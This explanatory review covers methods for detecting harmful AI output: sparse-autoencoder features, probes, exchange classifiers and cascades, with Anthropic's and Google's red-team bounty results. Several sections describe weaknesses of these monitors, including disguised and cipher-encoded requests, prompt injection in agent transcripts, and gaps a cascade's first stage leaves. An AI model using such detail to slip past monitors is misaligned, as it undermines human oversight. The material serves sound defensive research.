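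Their smoothness metric takes each feature that is active somewhere in a text and finds its largest change between adjacent tokens, relative to how much the activation vector changed at that step. It then averages over features and texts. Lower scores are smoother. The results for Gemma were:

| Autoencoder | All features | High-level group | Low-level group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
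| Matryoshka | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Standard | 0.13 | no groups | no groups |

Temporal training made the high-level features smoother and the low-level features less smooth, but left the smoothness of the dictionary as a whole almost unchanged. On Pythia, the high-level features scored 0.09 and 0.12, while both full dictionaries scored 0.12. The method is meant to produce this separation, but a monitor gains smoothness only if it excludes most of the dictionary.

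The metric is also a poor measure of how long a feature stays active, because it records only the largest jump. Suppose the activation vector moves by 50 at each step. A feature that switches on at strength 5 and stays on for 200 tokens scores 0.1, and so does one that alternates between 0 and 5 at every token. Halving a feature's strength everywhere also halves its score. A wavelet measure, which compares fast and slow fluctuations over the whole text, gives better support for the claim. On that measure, the high-level features scored 3.85 against 7.94 for Matryoshka, though the full dictionaries again differed little.

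The temporal autoencoder reconstructed Gemma's activations almost as well as the standard one. It captured 75% of the variance, the same as the Matryoshka autoencoder, while the standard one captured 76%. It did not fix feature absorption, which can stop a general "violence" feature from activating. The average absorption score was 0.24 for the temporal autoencoder and 0.22 for Matryoshka, a small difference given how much the scores varied.

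An experiment on Pythia showed that the negative examples in the contrastive loss do more than stop features from collapsing into constants. When the researchers replaced that loss with a plain penalty on differences between neighbouring tokens, the features still did not collapse, presumably because they had to reconstruct the activations. But accuracy fell by 7 points on subject and 10 on context. The high-level features also became jumpier, with a smoothness score of about 0.16, which is worse than the 0.12 for Matryoshka, which has no temporal loss.

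Another version compared each token with a random earlier one up to about 25 positions back. Accuracy at identifying the question rose by 11 points, but accuracy at identifying its subject fell by 2. Training features to persist for longer made them better at recognizing a particular passage, but not what it was about.

Bhalla and colleagues also joined unrelated texts end to end, including a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a maths question. The most active features generally changed at the boundaries, but some stayed active in the next text. The researchers suggest that the language model itself retains the earlier context. A monitor could raise a false alarm if a violence feature stayed active after a conversation moved from a war report to a recipe.

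Some of the best evidence that the features match their labels comes from steering, in which researchers strengthen a feature while the model writes. Strengthening a temporal feature for medical case reports produced readable case reports at every strength shown, while strengthening its Matryoshka counterpart by the same amounts eventually produced strings of repeated characters. Across 30 features, the temporal ones gave a better balance between changing the subject and keeping the text coherent. However, steering favours features that can be active everywhere, because it switches a feature on across the whole output.

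### Violence and crime in preference data

The work of Bhalla and colleagues comes closest to harm detection in a study of HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people compared two responses from an assistant and chose the better one. For the first 1,000 pairs in the part of the dataset about harmlessness, the researchers averaged each feature over each response and subtracted the average for the chosen responses from the average for the rejected ones. These are some of the 15 features with the largest differences:

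| Rank | Feature label | Rejected minus chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Varied text concepts | 0.167 |
| 2 | Etiquette and social behavior guidelines | 0.099 |
| 6 | Crime and malicious activities | 0.060 |
| 7 | Legal and formal language | 0.058 |
| 11 | The word "the" | 0.047 |
| 13 | Violent or aggressive behavior descriptions | 0.044 |

The list includes features for crime and violence, as one would hope. But the feature for the word "the" ranks above the one for violence, which is undesirable in a method meant to avoid features tied to particular words. The Matryoshka autoencoder's list was less informative and included "specific bicycle components".

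The researchers attribute some of the odd entries to response length. Rejected responses averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38, because raters often preferred a short, irrelevant reply to a longer one that complied with a harmful request. Features for formal language, quotations and transition words therefore partly tracked length. A model trained on these preferences could learn to favour short, useless replies.

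This comparison uses averages over a dataset and doesn't classify individual responses, so it doesn't test a detector. Suppose the violence feature had an average strength of 0.88 in 5% of the rejected responses and zero everywhere else. The difference would be 0.044, as in the table, but a detector that used this feature would miss 95% of the rejected responses. A slight increase across all the rejected responses would give the same difference and might be just as useless for telling two responses apart. "Rejected" also isn't the same as "harmful", since sometimes both responses in a pair were harmful.

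Bhalla and colleagues write that where harms are well known and easy to measure, it isn't clear that unsupervised features have any advantage over supervised methods such as probes. They see the main value of sparse features in steering and in finding patterns that nobody had thought to look for. This is a reason to use temporal features when studying a dataset, but it doesn't show that a monitor for weapons instructions or violent threats needs them.

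### A separate timescale for each feature

The 20/80 split fixes the share of slow features in advance and allows only two speeds. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) describes a method that learns a separate speed for each feature.

The researchers first checked whether features in standard autoencoders already persist. After a feature fires, later activations still point partly in its direction. In natural documents, this effect shrank roughly in proportion to τ^−0.32, where τ is the number of tokens since the feature fired. In a control text made of sentences from unrelated documents, the exponent was about −0.9. By these fits, the effect after 100 tokens is about 23% of its one-token value in natural documents and under 2% in the control. Some information about a topic therefore outlasts the word that triggered the feature, even without temporal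 training. However, this persistence helped reconstruction only slightly, since adding the previous token's features to the current reconstruction removed at most 0.89% of the remaining error.

The persistent autoencoder turns each feature's activation a(t) into a running state h(t):

h(t) = λ·h(t−1) + (1 − λ)·a(t)

This is the same exponential moving average that Cunningham and colleagues apply to their probe's logits, except that each feature has its own λ between 0 and 0.999. The decoder reconstructs the language model's activation from the states. If carrying a feature forward improves the reconstruction, training raises its λ. Most features ended up with a small λ. Luo and colleagues call the 1% of features with the highest λ (164 of 16,384) slow and the half with the lowest λ fast.

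One of the slow features on Gemma is labeled "text related to conflict, violence, and ethnic tensions", which is close to what a monitor for violent themes would need to detect. Its λ is 0.824, so without new activation its state halves in less than four tokens, and less than 0.01% remains after 50. The feature can bridge a gap of a few words, but to last through a battle scene it has to keep receiving new activation, which depends on the language model's activations at those later tokens.

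The results suggest that slow features carry topic information. In texts spliced together from five exam subjects, a classifier that used the slowest features predicted the current subject nearly as well as one whose features the researchers had selected using the subject labels. On Gemma, reconstruction explained 73% of the variance, the same as with a standard autoencoder. However, the representation is harder to read, with about 400 to 500 features in a nonzero state at each token, compared with about 20 active features in a standard autoencoder. Written explanations also predicted the activations of slow features less accurately than those of fast ones (0.79 versus 0.89 on Gemma).

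Luo and colleagues then tried monitoring for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for an AI agent in an email or web page the agent will read. They ran Gemma 2 2B on transcripts of agents built on Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model. They kept only failed attacks, so that a monitor could not succeed just by detecting a malicious action. They trained a linear probe at the last token of the untrusted text and applied it, unchanged, to tokens up to 350 positions later.

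The fast features and the standard autoencoders gave the best results at the end of the untrusted text, but their accuracy fell toward chance at later positions, where the slow features retained more of the signal. This supports using persistent features in a monitor that checks the transcript only occasionally. A monitor that scores every token could instead flag the injection when the evidence is strongest and store the flag. The probe was not trained on later positions, so the fall in accuracy does not show that the information disappeared.

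The researchers suggest that the slow signal lasts partly because the states carry it forward and partly because the same features fire again. Their example features mostly support repeated firing, since the largest λ among them is 0.918, which leaves about 1% of a state after 50 tokens. A feature at the 0.999 limit would keep 70% after 350 tokens, so the states could matter more if the probe relied on features that decay much more slowly than the examples. If most of the signal came from repeated firing, the language model was already carrying the information forward, and the persistent state only made it easier to read.

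### Training on the average of a whole turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, question the premise that features for concepts should vary smoothly. They observe that in an ordinary autoencoder such features often fire at scattered positions in a text. To address this, they average the language model's activations over a whole turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and train an otherwise ordinary autoencoder on the averages.

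Averaging activations favours whatever is present at many tokens. Suppose a topic contributes 1 unit in one direction at each of 100 tokens, while a rare word contributes 10 units in another direction at a single token. In the average, the topic still contributes 1 unit, but the word contributes only 0.1. Like averaging token scores, this helps detect a violent story but not a leaked PIN.

Der and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, over about 1.6 million assistant turns from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Each turn gets 128 active features, regardless of its length. The researchers compared these features with per-token features in two ways, both using a language model as the judge.

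In the coverage test, the judge saw a 24-part summary of a turn and two lists of feature labels, and chose the list that described the turn more completely. The turn-averaged features won 87.9% of these comparisons. In the discrimination test, the judge saw one list and had to pick the text it described out of ten. The judge was right 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% with per-token features ranked by their highest strength at any token. Averaged features describe the general character of a text well but lose specific details that may separate a safe chemistry answer from a dangerous one.

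The coverage result depends on how the judge is set up. Supplying the first words of the judge's reply, a common way to control its format, lowered the win rate from 83.1% to 49.1%, which is no better than chance. Two other judge setups still favoured turn-averaged features, as did a comparison of text embeddings that needed no judge, though by a small margin.

One of their examples is an assistant's claim that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. (The correct answer is 88.) The turn-averaged features included one labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the per-token features only described numbers and digits. The turn-averaged feature may activate because the answer is false, which would make it useful for detecting misinformation. Or it may activate on any puzzle of this type, and have got its label because the chatbots in the training data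 usually answered such puzzles wrong. Checking whether the feature stays off when the answer is right would distinguish the two.

In an experiment more directly related to harm, the researchers told Qwen to behave in an evil way in some conversations and to protect people's wellbeing in others, then looked for features that were much more active in the evil responses. Among the turn-averaged features, one for insulting and dismissive speech was 326 times as active in the evil responses as in the protective ones. Among the per-token features, summed over each response, one for jailbroken AI personas giving dangerous instructions was 203 times as active. So an ordinary autoencoder, not trained for persistence, can contain features for harmful responses, and summing each feature's activation over a response can reveal them. However, the prompts asked for extreme behaviour, and the experiment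 ranked the features but did not test them as detectors.

The labels were also less reliable for subtler behaviour. When the researchers told Qwen to invent facts, the top turn-averaged feature was labelled "Assistant declining to make predictions about uncertain future events", which sounds like the opposite of the instruction.

Turn-averaged features are also poorly suited to streaming detection. When applied to individual tokens, the autoencoder had a normalized error of 1.80, worse than the 1 it would get by outputting zeros. An operator could instead feed it the running average of the response so far, but Der and colleagues tested complete turns and documents, so their results don't show how well this would work on the first few sentences.

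### Smooth features without meaning

The argument for persistent features rests on an invalid inference from "meaning changes slowly" to "features that change slowly capture meaning". For example, a feature that indicates English text or a formal style can stay constant for pages without indicating anything about violence.

Smoothness can also come from arithmetic alone. The persistent autoencoder's formula gives

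h(t) − h(t−1) = (1 − λ)·(a(t) − h(t−1))

With λ = 0.9, the state moves only a tenth of the way toward the new activation at each token, whatever the feature represents. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their slow features are smooth partly by construction. On Gemma, they measured a smoothness score of 0.034 for the states of the slow features (lower is smoother) and 0.263 for the token-by-token activations that feed those states. Those activations are less smooth than the other autoencoders', which scored 0.13 to 0.15, so the smoothness comes from the averaging. Slow features also predict the subject of a text, which is better evidence that they capture meaning.

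Temporal autoencoders have a similar problem, since their loss directly rewards similarity between neighbours, and even the smoothness may not be reliable. When Luo and colleagues trained their own version, they matched the original high-level and low-level scores on Gemma but got the reverse on Pythia:

| Pythia-160m | High-level group | Low-level group |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by Bhalla and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.17 |
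| Retrained by Luo and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.11 |

They also found that the high-level features did not clearly stay active longer than the low-level ones. They were promoting a competing method, and their training setup may explain the discrepancy, since they weighted the two reconstruction errors 0.2 and 0.8, while the published formula weights them equally. Still, anyone building a monitor that depends on the high-level features being stable should check that they are.

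A study of video offers a more direct test. If smoothness were all that mattered, smoothing ordinary features after training should work as well as training the features to be smooth. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the two on short clips of hands moving objects. They took activations from DINOv2, a model trained on still images, and measured how strongly each feature's values in neighbouring frames correlated (coherence) and how often a linear classifier could identify the action out of 174 possibilities:

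| Features | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard autoencoder | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| Standard, with an exponential average added afterwards | 0.280 | 7.1% |
| Contrastive loss between frames | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Contrastive loss mostly between neighbouring parts of a frame | 0.306 | 18.3% |
| Contrastive loss between frames plus feature groups, tuned for coherence | 0.462 | 20.0% |

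Smoothing the features after training cut accuracy by 12 points, while training with a contrastive loss between frames raised it by about one point. Dokme and Vishwanath conclude that the benefit comes from learning better features rather than from smoothing. Luo and colleagues similarly found that, for text, adding an exponential average to a trained autoencoder worked less well than learning the features and their timescales together.

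However, the video result for smoothing afterwards is hard to interpret. An exponential average should normally raise the correlation between neighbouring frames a good deal, but here the best setting raised it by only 0.003, and another lowered it to 0.210. The procedure didn't make the features much smoother, so the fall in accuracy is weak evidence against smoothing.

The result is clearer in the rows for learned features, where raising coherence from 0.299 to 0.462 left accuracy about the same, and the features with a coherence of 0.306 did worse than the standard autoencoder. Smoother features were not consistently more informative about the action. The extra coherence also made reconstruction worse, with explained variance falling from 45% for the standard autoencoder to 28% for the most coherent one.

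The benefit also depended on the underlying model. On VideoMAE, which was trained on video and whose activations already combine information across frames, the contrastive loss barely changed accuracy. A language model's activations also already combine information across a text, because attention brings in what came earlier. Temporal training still helped Bhalla and colleagues predict a text's subject from 20 or fewer features, but a probe on raw activations isn't limited to 20 features and may benefit less.

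## The case for a second model that reads the whole exchange

Persistent features still come from the activations of the model writing the answer. The third view is that harm depends on the conversation as a whole, and that a monitor needs its own language model to judge it.

Suppose an assistant writes, "Tuesday is best. She is out until six, and the side door doesn't lock." This is a helpful answer if the user wants to leave a birthday present in a friend's kitchen, but it is help with a burglary if he has said that he plans to rob her. A monitor that reads only the response can't distinguish these cases, because the response is the same in both. The same problem arises when the prompt gives ordinary words a special meaning, or when parts of a conversation look harmless until someone puts them together.

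Cunningham and colleagues built an exchange classifier that first scores the prompt alone. It then reads the response in batches of tokens as the chatbot writes it, taking the earlier conversation into account each time. It stores its computations for the prompt so it doesn't process the prompt again for every batch.

Disguising a request makes the chatbot less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, correctly answered 74.2% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Its accuracy fell to 49% under one disguise and to 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the gap between the two, since it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce capability less. Under both disguises, the response could be understood without the prompt, so the figures don't show how much accuracy would fall under a disguise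 where it couldn't.

### Separate classifiers against an exchange classifier

Anthropic's earlier defence used two classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the response. To compare it with an exchange classifier, Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to attack both, with top bounties of $25,000 to $35,000 across their campaigns. The attackers had to find a single method for getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a serious vulnerability if, on at least six of the eight questions, the answer it produced earned at least half the score of an unguarded model's answer.

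The attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system (0.0187 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier (0.0089 per thousand). The exchange classifier's rate was a little under half the older system's, but the classifier needed 50% more computation.

These rates are based on 15 events in total. If both systems had been equally easy to break, about 3.7 of the 15 would be expected against the exchange classifier, given its share of the queries, and two or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The attackers' own time estimates agree with the rates, but there are even fewer of them. Four methods got answers to all eight questions from the older system, after an estimated 27 hours of work on average, and one did so against the exchange classifier, after an estimated 100 hours.

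The older system also protected a different chatbot, Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this difference matters much, because earlier work at Anthropic found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

A bigger problem is that the exchange classifier was also a larger model than the old response classifier. The older system used Claude Haiku 3.5 to read the prompts and a smaller model to read the responses. The new one used Haiku 3.5 for both, which accounts for the extra 50% in computation. So the improvement could come from seeing the prompt, from using a more capable model to read the responses, or from both. A cleaner experiment would give the same model the responses with and without their prompts.

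Reading the prompt can also cause mistakes. Astroware's first streaming guard mostly judged the prompt, so it often flagged safe answers to dangerous-sounding questions. The exchange classifier might make the same error, because Cunningham and colleagues reused their prompt classifier without training it specifically for exchanges. But it refused 0.038% of real traffic, compared with 0.073% for the older system, so the extra context didn't lead to more refusals overall.

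### What a probe already knows about the prompt

The burglary example is a much stronger argument against monitors that read only the response than against probes, because the chatbot's activations at each word of its answer can include information from the prompt through attention. Cunningham and colleagues therefore count their probe as an exchange classifier too.

Probes may even do better than a separate classifier on disguised requests. The chatbot has to interpret such a request to answer it correctly, so the meaning should appear somewhere in the chatbot's activations. A separate classifier has to interpret the request again, often with a smaller model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites a study by Youstra and colleagues in which probes defended against cipher-based attacks better than language models did.

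Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post for general readers, goes further, claiming that an attacker will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output. The post gives no experiment to support this. Optimising against a detector trained on activations can weaken it, and the Gemini researchers report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

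The stronger argument for a second model is that it can compute distinctions the chatbot may not. A chatbot's activations contain the information it uses to continue the text, which may not include whether an answer gives more detail than a textbook would. Fine-tuning a classifier on harmful and harmless exchanges changes the whole network so that it computes such distinctions. This could explain why the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the fine-tuned classifiers did, but nobody has tested that explanation.

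### The cascade

A language model may judge hard cases better than a probe, but running one as capable as the chatbot on every exchange could double the cost of the service. A cascade reduces this cost by screening every exchange with a detector that needs little compute and passing only the suspicious ones to the language model. Users don't see this handoff, so the first detector can raise many more false alarms than it could if each one led to a refusal.

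Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models. The second was based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and read about 10% of the traffic, and the first was about a third of its size. If running the second model on one exchange takes 1 unit of compute, the first uses about 0.33 units on every exchange and the second adds 0.1 on average. The first model therefore accounts for 77% of the 0.43-unit total.

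Replacing the first model with a probe therefore saves most of the compute. In the production system, a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5%. This uses about 0.055 units of compute on average, roughly an eighth of what the first cascade uses.

The production system uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the exchange classifier on everything. Part of that reduction didn't come from the cascade, because a newer second-stage model and better engineering had already cut compute by a factor of three. Anthropic estimates that the finished system would add about 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

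For an escalated exchange, the system combines the logits of the probe and the classifier:

z(final) = 0.55·z(probe) + 0.45·z(classifier)

Suppose the probe gives a chemistry student's question a logit of +2, or a probability of 88%, and the classifier gives it −4, or about 2%. The final logit is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or 33%, so a threshold of 50% would let the answer through. The classifier will decide most cases if its logits usually lie further from zero than the probe's, even though the formula gives the probe slightly more weight.

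The probe escalated 5.5% of real traffic, but the whole system flagged only 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it read. Used alone at the same threshold, the probe would have refused one query in 18.

The weakness of this design is that the classifier reads only the exchanges the probe escalates. If the probe escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the classifier flags 98% of those, the system catches about 96%. A perfect classifier would raise that only to 98%. Even an exchange that only a full language model could recognize as harmful must score high enough on the probe to be escalated. Escalating such an exchange is easier than classifying it correctly, because the probe can escalate one exchange in 18 without inconveniencing users.

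### How well the cascades held up

The table lists the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, with costs relative to the oldest:

| System | Chatbot guarded | Serious vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on everything | Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
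| Cascade of two language models | Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production system has the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, about 0.005 per thousand queries. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No method got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

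The ranking means little, though, because the production system's rate is based on a single serious vulnerability. At the two-model cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 on average, so finding one is about what we'd expect if the two cascades were equally strong. The 95% confidence interval for the production system even includes rates above the oldest system's. The compute figures are much more certain, and they are the main argument for the production system.

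The campaigns also differed, because for both cascades the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, showed attackers the old questions with their grading lists, and raised the top bounty to $35,000. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, so the table may understate how much the newer systems improved. But a bounty programme doesn't attract every kind of attacker. Experts outside it found universal methods against the two-model cascade, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

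Cunningham and colleagues published the work at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed machine learning conference. But Anthropic tested its own product, and nobody outside the company can rerun the campaigns. The refusal rates also come from Anthropic's own traffic, and they include any correct refusals as well as false alarms.

The production system refuses somewhat more traffic than the exchange classifier did, 0.050% compared with 0.038%. These figures come from different periods and different chatbots, so the probe may not have caused the increase. If it did, it adds about one refusal per 8,000 queries.

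### Why two monitors can beat one

In the second stage, Cunningham and colleagues used the probe's score as well as the classifier's verdict because the two monitors tend to fail on different exchanges.

When two equally noisy scores have errors with correlation ρ, averaging them multiplies the standard deviation of the error by √((1 + ρ)/2). Suppose that each monitor scores harmful exchanges two standard deviations above the threshold on average, with normally distributed errors. Each monitor alone misses 2.3% of them. The average of the two scores misses 2.0% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9, and 0.7% if the correlation is 0.3.

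The results on the researchers' fixed set of attacks fit this pattern. Combining the two fine-tuned language models helped only modestly. Adding the probe to the Haiku classifier helped more and used less compute than running two language models.

The probe helps because it is nearly as accurate as the classifier and makes different mistakes. Low correlation alone wouldn't be enough, since random numbers are uncorrelated with a classifier's scores and averaging them in would make the classifier worse. Cunningham and colleagues don't identify what the probe detects that the classifier misses. All three monitors were trained on similar exchanges, so the difference presumably comes from how they process an exchange. The probe applies one weighted sum to the activations of a large chatbot, while each classifier is a smaller network that processes the text directly.

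The researchers used the same attacks to test a range of thresholds for calling the classifier. The combined system could block more attacks than the Haiku classifier alone with a hundredth of the computation, by calling the classifier on about one exchange in a hundred. These attacks did not adapt to the system, so the result is weaker evidence about security than the red-team campaigns are. But the monitors were tested on identical attacks here, unlike in the campaigns, so the result is better evidence that they complement each other.

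### Google DeepMind's cascade

Google DeepMind built a similar cascade to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its second stage is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model prompted to classify the text without any fine-tuning.

The cascade has two thresholds. It treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower one and as harmful if the score is above the upper one. Gemini reads only the cases in between, and its verdict replaces the probe's. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, the classifier reads everything above a single threshold, including the exchanges with the highest probe scores. Google's rule saves computation on obvious attacks, but nothing corrects the probe when it scores a harmless request above the upper threshold.

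Calling Gemini on 8% of cases gave a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini alone. The error measure counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The researchers also report that a cascade of the two can beat Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. Sending more cases to Gemini eventually made the results worse, so the probe must have been right about some cases that Gemini got wrong. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost level.

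The confidence intervals are wide, however, and overlap for most of the settings that the researchers compared. They also drew the curve of cost against error by trying different thresholds on the test data, though they argue that adjusting a single parameter this way does little harm. The result supports using a cascade as a cheaper substitute for running Gemini on everything, but it doesn't establish that the cascade is more accurate. The experiment covered only prompts, so it doesn't test whether a second model helps to judge responses.

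### What the laboratories deploy

By mid-2026, Anthropic was using a cascade for cyber misuse as well as for weapons. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a probe that screens all traffic and a trained language model that reads what the probe flags. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers on harmful exchanges and on attacks that its automated red-teamers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts on its own, because these can enable widespread abuse.

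The cascade is one of several safeguards. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic lists real-time classifiers alongside controls on who can get an exemption, a bug bounty, threat intelligence, quick responses to new jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the model. Security professionals can apply to have the cyber blocks lifted. This helps when the same exchange is legitimate for one user and dangerous for another, because no monitor can tell those users apart from the conversation alone.

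Google has put probes for cyber misuse into the public versions of Gemini, and the experiments with the cascade informed that work. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on OpenAI's 2025 documents, describe OpenAI's system as also having two stages, but the first is a fast classifier that detects only whether a conversation is about biology. Such a filter is easier to build than a detector of harm, but it also sends harmless biology conversations, such as students' homework questions, to the second stage, which takes more compute.

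The 0.05% refusal rate does not apply to every deployment. According to Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's stronger cyber skills, so the classifiers will keep blocking some harmless requests. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but they trigger more often than those of Opus 5. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5*, a review on the newsletter thezvi, that Opus 5's classifiers trigger 85% less often than Fable's. Part of that difference comes from policy rather than accuracy, because Opus 5 lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code and Fable 5 did not. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak against Fable 5.1.

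A flag need not lead to a refusal. Claude Fable 5 has a safeguard for requests about developing advanced language models, and when it triggers, Anthropic has an Opus model take over. After a false alarm, the user still gets an answer, though a less capable one, which makes a low threshold easier to tolerate.

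## How much one token's activation says about the rest of the text

An exchange classifier can reread the whole conversation before it classifies an answer. A token-level probe has only the activation at the current token, so it can detect harm that spans a passage only if that activation contains information about the passage.

Attention can carry information about the rest of the text into one token's activation. Evidence that this happens can support three different claims. The weakest is that the activation contains the information. A stronger claim is that a linear probe can read it. The third is that the information is present at every token, not only at some, such as those at the ends of sentences.

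Suppose harmful passages produce the activations (1, −1) and (−1, 1), while harmless ones produce (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The two signs differ exactly when a passage is harmful, so the information is present, but a linear probe can't use it because no weighted sum puts both harmful points on one side of a threshold and both harmless points on the other. If the model computed these numbers only at full stops, even a nonlinear probe couldn't tell harmful passages from harmless ones at the other tokens.

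### Recognizing a passage from one token

Bhalla and colleagues tested whether a classifier can identify the source text from a single token's activation. They took the last 20 tokens of each exam question and trained classifiers to identify the question from one token at a time. The baseline, a linear classifier trained on raw activations without an autoencoder, can recover the question, so a linear probe can read some information about the passage from one token's raw activation.

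The results for the temporal autoencoder support the same conclusion. Its encoder receives one activation at a time and has no memory, so if its features identify the question, that information must have been in that one activation.

However, recognizing a passage is much easier than summarizing it. The classifier has to see tokens from every question in training, so it only needs some trace unique to each one. If a story about a sailing trip ends in a stabbing, the classifier could identify the story from a trace of the boat, even if the activation contained nothing about the violence. The test also used only the ends of questions, where the model has already processed nearly all of the text, so it doesn't show how much an activation contains near the start of a passage.

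The features that kept firing after the subject changed in the spliced texts could be evidence of a longer memory. The encoder can't carry a feature forward by itself, so either the activations still contained information about the earlier text, as Bhalla and colleagues suggest, or something in the new text also activated the feature. A feature for formal language, for example, could respond to a letter by Darwin and then to an encyclopedia article. Some features of ordinary autoencoders also stayed active throughout the same spliced text, which suggests that some features respond to almost any text. Running the later text by itself would distinguish between the two explanations. If the feature stayed off, the earlier text must have caused it to keep firing in the spliced version.

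In the same experiment, feature activations also varied within a single subject. In a multiple-choice biology question, some features rose and fell with each answer option, although the training had rewarded consistency between neighbouring tokens.

### Harmful requests in cipher

On ordinary text, a probe might do well just by reacting to individual words, such as the name of a nerve agent. Ciphers remove this shortcut. He et al. encoded exchanges with five ciphers that work on single characters. One replaces each character with its numerical code, so "gas" becomes 103 97 115. None of these numbers is harmful on its own, so a detector has to combine them to recover the meaning.

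Llama 3.1 8B could not interpret the ciphers at first, and probes on its activations had an AUROC of about 60%, close to chance. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to understand the ciphers. Without retraining, the probe from the original model reached an AUROC of 98.85%, compared with 99.90% on plain text.

This is good evidence that an activation can contain meaning the model assembled from several tokens, and that a linear probe can read it. It also suggests that the model represents a harmful request similarly whether or not the text is encoded, since the same probe weights worked for both. But assembling a word from its letters requires much less context than recognizing a theme across several paragraphs. And because the probe's final score came from the highest-scoring parts of the text, the signal may have been absent from many other tokens.

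No probe can detect a meaning that the model's activations don't represent. The probe failed before fine-tuning for this reason, even though the encoded text contained all the information needed to recognize the request.

### Averaging the activations of a whole text

*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SIREN, a detector built on existing language models without changing them. SIREN averages activations over the whole text before classifying it. For each layer, the researchers train a linear probe on the average activation and keep the numbers the probe weights most heavily. They join the selected numbers from all layers, giving more weight to layers whose probes did well, and pass them to a small neural network.

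The researchers compared SIREN with guard models that other teams had made by fine-tuning the same language models. The table gives the average macro F1 on seven benchmarks of harmful prompts and responses:

| Language model | SIREN | Fine-tuned guard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

SIREN had an advantage because it was trained on the training portions of the same seven benchmarks, so it could learn how each one defines harmful content. But it also beat the guard models on Think, a set of reasoning traces that was not in its training data. The activations of general-purpose models therefore contain a good deal of information about harm, even without safety fine-tuning.

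A guard model's activations can also contain information that its verdict doesn't use. When Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on the activations of Llama Guard 3 8B, it reached an average F1 of 87.1, compared with 77.0 for the guard itself. Some of that gain probably comes from training on the benchmarks.

It is less clear how much of this a linear probe can detect. On Qwen3 4B, the best linear probe on a single layer reached an average F1 of about 79%, roughly eight points below the full system. The full system combines layers and uses a nonlinear classifier, so either could explain the gap. The useful information was concentrated in a small part of the activations. On Llama 3.2 1B, SIREN reached 84.0 with 571 of about 32,700 activation values and 85.7 with all of them.

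Averaging can turn a very weak signal into a strong one, so none of these results shows that the information is present at every token. Suppose harm shifts some number in each activation by a tenth of its standard deviation. A probe on one token would do barely better than chance. If the noise is independent across 400 tokens, averaging divides its standard deviation by 20, so the shift becomes two standard deviations and is easy to detect. Neighbouring tokens share much of their context, so the real gain is smaller, but a probe on the average can still succeed when each token carries very little information.

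Jiao and colleagues write that SIREN can be viewed as working on an average of token-level safety signals, without relying on any "inherently global or sequence-specific feature". For a linear classifier this would be exactly right, because scoring the average activation gives the same result as averaging the token scores:

w·[(x₁ + x₂)/2] + b = [(w·x₁ + b) + (w·x₂ + b)]/2

SIREN's final classifier is nonlinear, though, so its score for the average activation can differ from the average of its scores for each token. Suppose the first number in an activation indicates a dangerous chemical and the second indicates an intention to hurt someone. One token's activation is (2, 0) and another's is (0, 2). A small neural network can compute the smaller of the two numbers, which is 0 for both tokens. The average activation is (1, 1), so the same network outputs 1. It therefore detects the combination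 in the average even though neither token contains it. SIREN might work this way on some texts, but we can't tell from its scores for whole texts.

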